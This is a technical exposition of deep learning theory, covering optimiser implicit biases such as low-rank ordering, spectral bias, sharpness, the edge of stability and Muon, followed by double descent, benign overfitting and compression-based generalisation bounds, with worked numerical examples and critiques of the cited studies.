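A deep linear network has several layers with no non-linear step between them, so it can only compute linear functions, but gradient descent trains it quite differently from a single layer. The singular value decomposition splits any linear map into separate patterns. Each pattern sends one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called its singular value. The rank of the map is the number of patterns with non-zero strength.

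Suppose the data contain one pattern of strength 10 and another of strength 1. In a single layer, with suitably scaled inputs, the learned strength $\sigma$ of a pattern whose true strength is $s$ grows as $d\sigma/dt = s - \sigma$. Both patterns are then 63% complete at time 1. In a two-layer network the learned strength is a product, $\sigma = ab$, with one factor from each layer, and the gradient for each factor is multiplied by the other. If the two factors start out equal,

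$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma).$$

A pattern with a very small $\sigma$ hardly grows at first, then grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$. If the strong and weak patterns both start at 0.0001, the strong one has reached 9.998 at time 1, while the weak one is still below 0.001. The weak one reaches half its strength only at about time 4.6. Saxe and colleagues solved these equations in 2014 for uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and initial weights aligned with the patterns.

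The order in which the optimiser learns patterns can decide the final answer when more than one answer fits the data. For example, a two-by-two table might have 1 and 2 in its top row, and 2 and an unknown entry in its bottom row. Any number in the last cell fits the data. If the model stores the table as a product of two matrices and starts from very small values, the strongest pattern grows first and can fit the three known entries by itself. A single pattern makes the second row a multiple of the first, so the missing entry comes out close to 4. By then the loss is nearly zero, so there is almost no gradient to make a second pattern grow. A model with a separate parameter for each cell would leave the missing entry at its initial value, because that parameter receives no gradient.

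Simon and colleagues call this a greedy low-rank bias. They cite work in which smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier batches and an explicit penalty on the weights each make it stronger.

### Low frequencies before high ones

Networks with non-linear steps show a similar order, in which they fit slow variations in the target before rapid ones. Rahaman and colleagues named this spectral bias in 2019. The clearest derivation replaces the network by its linear approximation around the initial parameters $\theta_0$:

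$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is linear in the parameters, so the least-squares argument applies with $\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)$ in place of $x_i$. Gradient descent reaches the perfect fit with the smallest change in the parameters. The neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0),$$

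measures how much a step that changes the output at $x$ also changes it at $x'$. The kernel splits the error into patterns, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$, and with small steps the error in a pattern shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$.

In common architectures, a step that raises the output at one input also raises it at nearby inputs, so patterns that vary slowly have much larger eigenvalues than patterns that alternate rapidly. If a slow pattern has eigenvalue 1 and a rapid one has eigenvalue 0.01, then at time 5 less than 1% of the error in the slow pattern remains, compared with 95% of the error in the rapid one.

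The approximation is accurate for some very wide networks whose parameters barely move. According to Simon and colleagues, it often overestimates how many examples real networks need, because it keeps their internal features fixed. Despite the ordering, networks can eventually learn rapid variations, as their memorisation of random labels shows. The ordering affects the finished function when training stops early, or by shaping how the function behaves between the training points.

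### Flat and sharp minima

Another account of the optimiser's preference concerns the shape of the loss around a solution. The sharpness of a minimum is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). At a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy than training with small ones.

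The gradient on a small batch is the full gradient plus random noise, which is stronger for smaller batches. The proposed mechanism is that this noise keeps shaking the parameters, making it hard for them to stay in a narrow valley. Large steps can have a similar effect without noise because they overshoot a narrow valley. Flat solutions may predict better because, as Wilson points out, they tend to have wider decision boundaries and are easier to compress. They are easier to compress because a parameter that can vary without harm needs fewer digits to write down.

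Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that sharpness depends on how the network is parameterised. Consider a single ReLU unit with incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$, both positive, so that it outputs $abx$ for positive $x$. The settings $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function. With one training example, $x=1$ and $y=1$, and the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the sharpness at a perfect fit is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. Rescaling the weights can therefore make a solution about fifty times sharper without changing any prediction, so sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises.

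Wilson accepts this but does not think the link between flatness and generalisation is a coincidence. He notes that SGD and penalties on the weights also depend on how the network is parameterised. One can also compare functions by their flattest weight settings, a comparison that rescaling cannot affect. To compute $cx$, the unit needs $ab = c$, so the smallest possible value of $a^2+b^2$ is $2c$. Steeper functions in this model therefore have a higher minimum sharpness, and limiting sharpness also limits slope. It is much less clear whether such a simple relation holds for a large network.

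### The edge of stability

The step size sets such a limit. In the example with one datum and the target 5, the curvature of the loss along $(1,2)$ is 5, and each step multiplies the error by $1 - 5\eta$. If $\eta$ is larger than 0.4, this factor is below $-1$, so the weights jump back and forth across the solution and the error grows. In general, gradient descent on a quadratic loss is unstable in any direction where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$.

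Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks train right at this limit. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which calculates each step from the whole training set. Sharpness rose gradually to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss still kept falling, though unevenly.

Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why the sharpness stops rising. When it exceeds $2/\eta$, the parameters start to bounce across the valley. If they bounce by a distance $\delta$ on either side and the sharpness is $S$, the average loss is roughly

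$$L + \tfrac12 S\delta^2,$$

so the parameters also drift along the valley towards places where $S$ is smaller. Once $S$ falls below $2/\eta$, the bouncing dies down. A step size of 0.01 therefore allows a sharpness of about 200, and a step size of 0.1 only about 20. Simon and colleagues report that later work by Cohen's group closely predicted the average path of realistic networks from ordinary descent plus a penalty on curvature.

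The link between step size and sharpness is well tested and holds without random noise. The link from sharpness to test accuracy is weaker. Simon and colleagues' list of open problems includes why sharpness rises and why reducing it sometimes improves generalisation.

### Training without gradient noise

Carefully tuned full-batch training can generalise about as well as SGD, which suggests that the noise in SGD is not essential. In one experiment, *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) used a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. With the default settings, full-batch training ended at sharp solutions and neither fitted the data nor generalised well. After changes to the training procedure, the network reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. That version still made random changes to the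 images, but accuracy was also above 95% without them, when the gradient had no randomness.

The changes were longer training, a tight limit on the size of each gradient, and explicit regularisation. The regularisation follows from earlier calculations, which found that SGD with step size $\tau$ behaves approximately like very small steps on the modified loss

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\tau}{4}\times\text{average over batches of }\|\nabla L_B(\theta)\|^2,$$

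where $L_B$ is the loss on batch $B$. Suppose two batches pull the parameters equally hard in opposite directions. The full gradient is zero, so full-batch descent stops there, but the penalty is positive, so SGD tends to move on to places where the batches agree. Geiping and colleagues could supply this preference as a penalty in the loss instead of getting it from noise.

Wilson cites this experiment, together with the guess-and-check results, as evidence that the implicit bias of stochastic optimisation is unnecessary for generalisation. The noise does seem to be unnecessary. But Geiping and colleagues substituted another preference for the one that comes with the noise, so their result does not show that every way of reaching zero training error generalises equally well. They also kept an architecture that practitioners had probably chosen because it works well with SGD.

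### An optimiser that learns all patterns at once

Replacing the optimiser while keeping the network and data the same gives more direct evidence of its effect. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, a newer optimiser that trains language models quickly and that DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Muon treats the update to each weight matrix as a set of patterns with different strengths and sets all the strengths to about 1, so strengths of 10 and 1 would both become about 1.

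This removes the order in which a deep linear network learns patterns. In the two-layer example, both factors of each pattern now grow at a constant rate, so $\sigma = t^2$ until the pattern is complete. The weak pattern is complete at time 1, when the strong one has reached 1 out of 10, and the strong one is complete at about 3.2. With gradient descent, the network had learned almost all of the strong pattern and almost none of the weak one by time 1. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues, and prove a similar one for a simplified version of attention, the component that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text.

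They then looked for tasks where losing this ordering hurts. In one, a linear network received one of four numbers from one of seven sources, each with its own code for the numbers, and had to send the matching vector to one of seven destinations. The answer depended only on the number. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination, and both SGD and a simplified Muon fitted these perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers for the other 35, and its shared middle layer had a rank of about 4, matching the four numbers. The network trained with the simplified Muon had memorised the training combinations separately and did poorly on the other 35.

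Speed is again the explanation. A representation shared by all the combinations receives a gradient from each, so it grows faster under SGD than separate solutions do. Muon's equal update strengths cancel this advantage.

In another task, a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) with two attention layers had to continue sequences that go around a cycle of eight numbers with a fixed skip. With skip 3, for example, the sequence is 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The training skips were 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test skip was −2. The SGD network did nearly as well on skip −2 as on skip 2, while the Muon network did badly on skip −2 and the Adam network also failed.

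This result is fragile. In their appendix, Dragutinović and colleagues report that SGD also failed on skip −2 when they used the cross-entropy loss, layer normalisation, or the usual feed-forward layers of a transformer. Language models normally have all three. SGD also performed poorly when they made the attention heads smaller. The experiments therefore show that changing the optimiser can turn a general solution into a memorised one, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in a large language model.

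Learning the strongest pattern first is not always an advantage either. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied more on the digit and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, Muon did better because SGD learned the pixel first. SGD's order of learning helps when the strongest pattern will remain reliable.

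### How long the starting point matters

In the least-squares example, training never removed the influence of the starting point. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how far this is true of real image networks. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 25 scales of initial weights between 0.1 and 2.5, with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,250 runs. Every run used an initial step size of 0.001 and 300 passes through the data. For each training procedure, they averaged the test accuracy at each scale and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. A large difference means that the trained network still depends on the scale of its initial weights.

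With plain SGD and batches of 128, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale of the initial weights. Test accuracy was 85.0% with the smallest initial weights and 58.6% with the largest. Further experiments used larger steps and $L_2$ regularisation, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step.

| Training procedure | Spread in test accuracy, batch size 16 | Spread in test accuracy, batch size 128 |
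|---|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 9.7 points | 23.8 points |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |
| SGD, step size 0.01, $L_2$ strength 0.01 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 1.6 points | 4.3 points |

With batches of 128, the spread was 4.7 points for AdamW (a version of Adam with weight shrinkage) and 4.0 points for Muon. Extending the slow SGD runs to 5,000 passes made almost no difference. A standard recipe with a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight shrinkage and random changes to the images reduced the spread to 0.0 points and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

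Das and colleagues explain the pattern with the two-weight model from the flatness example. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent never changes the imbalance $a^2 - b^2$. With steps of size $\eta$ and a current error of $r$, each step multiplies it by

$$1 - \eta^2r^2,$$

so the imbalance disappears very slowly when $\eta$ is small. $L_2$ regularisation of strength $\lambda$ removes it at a rate proportional to $\eta\lambda$ per step, which is usually much faster. For SGD with batch size $b$, this suggests measuring training by the sum of $\eta^2/b$ over all steps, not by the number of passes. The slow SGD runs with batches of 128 reach only about 0.0007 on this measure after 300 passes, and 0.012 after 5,000. With batches of 16 and a step size of 0.01, the total is about 4.7, and there the spread is much smaller. Das and colleagues treat these formulas as a guide and not as a theorem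 about ResNets.

They conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter–function map at initialisation. The experiment does not quite establish this. It varies the scale of the initial weights, while the parameter–function map stays the same throughout training. Their networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant leaves the function unchanged but alters the relative size of each training step. Making those weights 25 times larger makes each SGD step 625 times smaller relative to them. Part of the spread may therefore come from steps that were far too small, rather than from a more complicated starting function like those of the chaotic tanh networks.

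### What belongs to the architecture and what to the optimiser

In the initialisation experiment, SGD with batches of 128 still averaged 58.6% accuracy when it started from the largest initial weights, far above the 10% expected from guessing. Random networks that fit their data also generalise. Together, these results make it unlikely that a special property of SGD explains why networks generalise at all. Madhow and Wang ask a related question, whether theories of the optimiser rely too much on particular pairings of optimiser and loss function.

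But the optimiser's contribution is substantial. The test accuracy of the same network, trained on the same data to nearly perfect training accuracy, can differ by 26 points depending on how training starts and proceeds. In the routing task, the choice of optimiser determined whether the network learned the rule.

The contributions of the optimiser and the architecture also interact. Gradient descent favours small changes in the *parameters*, and the architecture determines how these change the function. Under the same optimiser, the missing table entry stayed at its initial value when each cell had its own parameter, and went to 4 when the table was a product of two matrices. Conversely, in the same network, gradient descent produced the ordering of patterns and Muon did not. A claim that networks "prefer simple functions" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the optimiser and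 the architecture.

### Towards a mechanics of learning

Most of these results describe a simplified model or one measurable quantity. Simon and colleagues argue that such results are starting to form a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. Like physics, it would predict the typical behaviour of coarse quantities, such as the loss or the sharpness, instead of proving worst-case guarantees. They think deep learning is well suited to this because researchers know the exact update rule and can record every weight at every step.

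Part of their evidence comes from solvable models, such as deep linear networks and linearised networks, which reproduce behaviour seen in real ones. They also cite empirical regularities such as the edge of stability and scaling laws, which describe how test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, computation or parameters. Theory now also helps researchers choose training settings. By analysing infinitely wide networks, they worked out how to adjust the initial weights and step sizes as a network gets wider so that the best step size stays almost constant. Engineers can then tune a small model and use the result for a large one. Quite different architectures also often behave similarly. For example, image generators with two different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that one explanation could cover both.

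Simon and colleagues acknowledge that much is missing from the theory, which still plays little part in the everyday training of networks. No general solvable model has both several layers and non-linear functions of its inputs. Nobody can reliably calculate the exponents of the scaling laws in advance, or explain why Adam and Muon train language models better than SGD does. They expect major progress on these problems within the next decade.

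The successes so far are also mostly in predicting how training proceeds, such as how fast the loss falls, how sharp the minimum is and which step size works. It is harder to predict which function a realistic network will learn when many fit the training data perfectly. Simon and colleagues leave open whether networks minimise any precise measure of complexity among the functions that fit, and if so, whether that measure is the norm of the weights, the length of a program, the size of a circuit or something else.

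## Why oversized models that fit their data exactly can still predict well

Adding parameters to a model enlarges the set of solutions that fit the training data perfectly, so the inductive biases of the architecture and optimiser select from more options. According to classical statistics, a model with too few parameters cannot represent the pattern in the data (high bias, in the statistical sense of systematic error), while one with too many also fits the noise, so its predictions change a lot from one training sample to the next (high variance). On this view, test error should follow a U-shaped curve as the model grows, with the best model somewhere in the middle.

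### The second fall in test error

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, continued the curve to much larger models. In their clearest experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The first layer was random and fixed, so training only set the weights on its outputs, or features. When many sets of weights fitted the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

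Test error followed the U until there were 10,000 features, one for each example. At this point, called the interpolation threshold, the model can only just fit its data, and the classifier was no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. The version with infinitely many features predicted best. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent, and also found it in random forests and in small networks with every layer trained. For a network with ten outputs and 4,000 training digits, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

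The effect was known before it had this name. Wilson traces it at least to work by the physicist Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

### Why the peak appears in linear regression

A linear model with two training examples can produce the whole curve. Suppose the true value for each input is the average of its two features. The first example has features (1, 1) and the correct label, 1. The second has features (1, 1.01) and the label 1.1, which is 0.095 too high. The model is then tested on a new input with features (1, 0.5), whose true value is 0.75.

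| Features in the model | Fitted weights | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| First and second | −9, 10 | −4 | 4.75 |
| First, second and an irrelevant third | 0.50, 0.50, 0.095 | 0.75 or 0.845 | 0 or 0.095 |

The model with two features is at the threshold, because two equations determine its two weights. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $0.01\,w_2 = 0.1$, so $w_2$ is 10 and the first weight is −9. The examples hardly differ in the second feature, so fitting the wrong label requires a large weight on that feature.

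The third feature is unrelated to the true value. It is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, so a weight of 0.095 on it accounts for the wrong label almost exactly, and the other two weights can stay close to their true values. Many sets of weights now fit the data perfectly, and the table shows the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. Adding a feature can never increase this smallest norm, because giving the new feature a weight of zero reproduces the old fit. Belkin and colleagues show the same effect with ten data points on a line. With 40 random features, the fitted curve swung wildly and its scaled norm was about 695. With 4,000 features, the curve was much smoother and the norm was about 159.

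The singular values of the table of training features measure how much the examples vary in each direction. Fitting the data divides the noise in each direction by its singular value, so a very small singular value produces huge weights. *Double Descent Demystified*, a post for ICLR Blogposts, derives the peak from three factors, and Schaeffer reports that the peak disappears if any of them is missing. Small singular values are the best-known factor. The second is a wrong label. With a correct one, the two-feature model in the toy example would have weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The third is a new input that differs from the training examples along a direction in which they barely vary. The input (2, 2) does not differ in that direction, so the model with weights −9 and 10 correctly predicts 2.

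For $d$ independent, normally distributed features of equal variance and $n$ training examples, the average contribution of label noise with variance 1 to the squared test error has a simple form:

$$\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \text{ for } d < n-1, \qquad \frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \text{ for } d > n+1.$$

| Features, with 100 examples | Added error from noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
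| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The peak depends on the number of features relative to the number of examples, so adding data can make predictions worse. With 110 features, going from 25 examples to 100 raises the noise term from 0.3 to 11, because it brings the model close to its threshold.

These formulas leave out the error from missing part of the true pattern. The smallest-norm fit can only recover the part of the true weights that lies in the span of the training inputs. On average, that part accounts for a fraction $n/d$ of the weights' squared length. With 1,000 equally strong features and 100 examples, noise adds little error, but the model misses 90% of the signal. A second descent to a low error requires features of unequal strength. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, proves that double descent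 appears even when the prediction problem stays fixed and only the number of random projections of its inputs grows.

### Where the peak appears and how to remove it

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) extended the observation to modern networks. They also found that test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. To cover both cases, they defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training and larger models both raise it. They conjectured that test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set. The updated version of their paper reports cases where even quadrupling the training data made test performance worse.

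According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the peak appears in convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers trained without early stopping or regularisation. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) conclude in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* that noisy labels strongly influence whether the effect appears, which agrees with the role of the wrong label in the toy example.

An approximate Bayesian average over many networks can remove the double descent peak. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% or 100% of the labels replaced at random. They compared ordinary SGD networks with the averaged predictions of networks sampled by a noisy version of SGD, which approximates a Bayesian posterior. When all labels are random, the best possible prediction gives each class a probability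 of 10%, for a loss of 2.303. At one width near the peak, the SGD networks were often confidently wrong. Their average loss was 8.659, equivalent to giving the actual label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The averaged predictions stayed close to 10% for each class and had a loss of 2.303.

Cheng and Spiegel take this as evidence that much of the peak comes from relying on a single trained network instead of a Bayesian average. They do not show that their sampling reached the true posterior, and averaging 16 ordinary SGD networks reduced the peak for random labels without removing it. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) also shows that Bayesian estimators can themselves have double descent, so Bayesian averaging does not always remove the peak.

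Researchers also dispute how much of double descent comes from using the number of parameters to measure complexity. In the random-forest experiment, Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree and then added more trees, so the horizontal axis changed meaning near the peak. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that the second descent disappears with a better measure of complexity. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) replies that such measures rule out a second descent by construction. By its own measure, double descent is real for models with fixed features, including random forests, but may be an artefact in the MNIST network with trained layers, where Belkin and colleagues changed how they initialised the weights at the threshold. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures complexity separately for training and test inputs, and finds that larger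 networks do not necessarily compute more complex functions on test inputs, which would reconcile the second descent with the classical U-shaped error curve.

The double descent peak has little practical importance for large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the peak generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, possibly because of early stopping and SGD. Many language models are also not overparameterised. Research on double descent is still useful because it shows why parameter count is a poor guide to overfitting.

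### When fitted noise does little harm

In the toy example, the third feature absorbed a labelling error and left the useful weights almost unchanged. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens for smallest-norm linear regression. Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy data perfectly and its test error still approaches the best possible value as the amount of data grows.

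Their condition concerns the variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the inputs in different directions. After setting aside the $k$ strongest directions, the effective rank of the rest is

$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots}{\lambda_{k+1}}.$$

The signal has to lie in strong directions, few enough for $n$ examples to determine their weights. The remaining directions have to be individually weak and similar in strength, with an effective rank much larger than $n$. If they are equally strong, their effective rank is the number of directions. The total variance also has to be small compared with $n\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the strongest direction, or the model will miss too much of the signal.

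Suppose that the inputs have variance 1 in five directions and variance 0.00001 in each of another 100,000, and that there are 100 training examples. In the weak directions, each example has a random pattern of tiny values, nearly perpendicular to every other example's pattern. The model can fit the noise in one label by adding a small multiple of that example's pattern to the weights. This makes the prediction for that example match its label but changes other predictions very little, because the patterns of other inputs, including new ones, barely overlap with it. Fitting the noise this way adds only about 0.1% of the noise variance to the test error. Estimating the five useful weights from noisy labels adds about 5%, as it would in a model without the weak directions.

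If 200 weak directions share the same total variance instead, the patterns overlap much more. The fitted noise then adds roughly 100% of the noise variance, according to the formula for equally strong features.

How quickly the variances fall determines whether the damage disappears with more data. It disappears only if there is a $k$ that is small compared with $n$ and for which $r_k$ is at least as large as $n$.

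| Variance of direction $i$ | Effective rank $r_k$ | Damage from noise as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $1/(i \log^2 i)$ | About $k\log k$ | Shrinks to zero (benign) |
| Proportional to $1/i^2$ | About $k$ | Settles at a constant level (tempered) |
| Proportional to $2^{-i}$ | 2 | Grows (harmful) |

In the first row, $k$ can be about $n/\log n$, so the share of the noise that remains is of order $1/\log n$, which is still about 7% with a million examples. In the second row, $k$ has to grow in proportion to $n$, so the share never shrinks. In the third, the tail never has enough room for the noise, however many leading directions are taken out. Benign overfitting with a fixed set of variances therefore needs a heavy tail, in which the variances fall barely fast enough for their sum to be finite.

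A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, is a simple example of tempered overfitting. If 10% of its training labels are wrong, it gives a wrong answer on about 10% of new cases, even with unlimited data. The random-label experiments also look more tempered than benign, since test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. People often use "benign overfitting" loosely for any model that fits noise and still predicts tolerably.

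Norms other than the Euclidean norm also matter, because optimisers such as sign descent lead to different solutions. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the effective-rank conditions to any norm. But *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the results can change completely between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs, even for the well-studied norm that sums the absolute values of the weights. Results for Gaussian data are therefore weak evidence about images or text. All of these theorems also concern linear models with fixed features.

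### Counting the directions that the data determine

Effective dimensionality replaces the parameter count with a count of the directions that matter. For a matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and a chosen constant $\alpha > 0$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}.$$

An eigenvalue much larger than $\alpha$ adds nearly 1 to the total, and a much smaller one adds nearly 0. With $\alpha = 1$, eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 add 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.01, for a total of about 2.4. Applied to the Hessian of the training loss, the formula counts the sharp directions, where the data tightly constrain the parameters.

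*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that effective dimensionality closely tracks generalisation among models with almost no training loss, even though it uses only training data. Wilson's version of the experiment used ResNet-18 networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. As width increased, effective dimensionality rose until the interpolation threshold and then fell together with the test loss.

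Wilson argues that once many weight settings fit the data perfectly, the loss no longer distinguishes between them. As the network grows, flat solutions make up a larger share of the volume of good fits, so training is more likely to find one. Effective dimensionality is a useful summary of the second descent, but it does not guarantee low test error, because rescaling the weights can change it, just as it changes sharpness.

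### A guarantee for rules with short descriptions

Classical bounds become uninformative once a model can fit random labels. The countable-hypothesis bound avoids this by looking at the rule that training found, and not at every rule the model could have found. Give each possible rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, every rule satisfies

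$$\text{test error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Test error here means the expected error on new cases from the same source. For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the test error exceeds the training error by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Training chooses its rule after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover all the rules at once. We therefore allow each rule $h$ a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = P(h)\,\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root in the bound. The probability that at least one rule fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most $\delta$.

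If $P(h) = 2^{-b}$ for a rule with a description of $b$ bits, in a code where no description is the beginning of another, then the bound rewards short descriptions. With 60,000 examples in two classes and $\delta = 0.05$, it gives:

| Length of the description | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.24 |
| 60,000 bits | 0.59 |

The last row covers memorised random labels. There are too few short programs to describe more than a tiny fraction of the $2^{60{,}000}$ possible labellings, so a rule that reproduces a random one needs about one bit per label. Its training error is zero, but the bound on its true error is 0.59, which is worse than guessing. The bound should be this high because the rule's true error on new random labels is 0.5. A 1,000-bit rule that fits real labels perfectly has a guaranteed error below 8%, even if it comes from a model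 that could have memorised any labels.

To apply the bound, one trains a network by any method, compresses it and measures the file size. Compression is essential because without it the added term can be too large for the bound to be useful. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has about 1.65 million parameters, which take 53 million bits to store at 32 bits each. With 50,000 training images, the added term would be about 19. The file size is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the rule, so a better compression method can only improve the guarantee.

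The only restriction on the weights $P(h)$ is that they cannot depend on the training examples in the bound. The bound still holds if they are chosen poorly, but it is looser. The weights do not have to describe how the network was trained or what anyone believes about the problem.

### From single rules to regions of parameters

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this guarantee to a distribution $Q$ of solutions. They bound the average error of solutions drawn from $Q$, and they replace $\ln 1/P(h)$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which measures how much $Q$ differs from the prior $P$.

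This can make the bound much smaller. Suppose the prior spreads a parameter evenly over an interval of length 1, and any value within a stretch of length 0.1 fits the data equally well. Specifying an exact 32-bit value takes 32 bits, but narrowing the interval to that stretch takes only $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Flat solutions therefore take few bits to describe. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to the settings that fit the training set, the divergence is exactly $\ln 1/P(S)$, the quantity in the bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues for randomly sampled networks.

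The guarantees have become much stronger. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues showing, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Under the simple countable-hypothesis bound, even a rule with no training errors would need a description shorter than about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, to get that figure from 50,000 images. Wilson also reports that recent bounds can get tighter as networks grow, because larger trained networks often compress into smaller files.

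Generalisation bounds need further changes to cover language models, because a language model's loss has no upper limit and successive tokens (words or parts of words) are not independent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token, and it can be capped by mixing a small uniform guess into every prediction. If 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least 1 in 5 million, and the loss can't exceed about 15.4. Wilson cites bounds by Lotfi and colleagues (2024) and Finzi and colleagues (2025) that are informative for models with billions of parameters. He adds that the newest bounds apply to the models themselves, not to specially compressed versions, and are consistent with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of training text.

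### Is any of this special to deep learning?

Wilson argues that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models all follow from combining a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions. He concludes that they are neither mysterious nor unique to neural networks.

To support this, he reproduces the effects with much simpler methods. A 150th-degree polynomial with the same kind of penalty as his 15th-degree one gives reasonable curves for both simple and complicated patterns, but can also pass through every point of pure noise. For both a ResNet and the Gaussian process he trained on noisy CIFAR-10 labels, the marginal likelihood falls as the labels become noisier, so PAC-Bayes bounds can distinguish real labels from random ones, which VC dimension cannot do. A linear model with weakly informative random features shows double descent.

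The polynomial's behaviour depends on the exact preference. In a well-known textbook, Bayesian model comparison favours polynomials of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this to a prior that treats all coefficients alike, and argues that one that shrinks the higher-order coefficients more could favour an arbitrarily high degree. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) shows a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every data point and still stays close to the true curve. It uses Legendre polynomials instead of plain powers of $x$. The choice matters because the curve with the smallest weights in one basis can have large weights in another.

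Soft preferences can also replace restrictions built into an architecture. Finzi and colleagues found in 2021 that a network with a mild preference for rotational symmetry often matched a network with the symmetry built in, and did significantly better when the data were only approximately symmetric.

Wilson grants that neural networks are distinctive in other ways, mainly in that they learn representations. A polynomial or an ordinary Gaussian process combines fixed features of its input, while a network also learns the features, and with them a measure of which inputs are similar. Two photographs of different people facing the same way may have very different pixels, but a network that learns to predict the angle of a face can place them close together in its later layers. A single network can also apply to very different kinds of data. For example, a language model trained only on text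 can make competitive forecasts of numerical time series without any change to its parameters. Neural networks also show mode connectivity, which means that separately trained networks that compute different functions are often joined by a simple curve of parameter settings along which the training loss stays close to zero. He regards all of these as matters of degree, since some other methods also learn features.

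His main claim holds up well. A polynomial that fits noise and still predicts sensibly refutes the idea that only deep networks can do so. But the polynomial's preference for simplicity comes from an explicit penalty, so the comparison shows that such a preference would be sufficient to produce the behaviour, without showing how a network comes to have one. The features, which he agrees are distinctive, also determine which functions count as simple.

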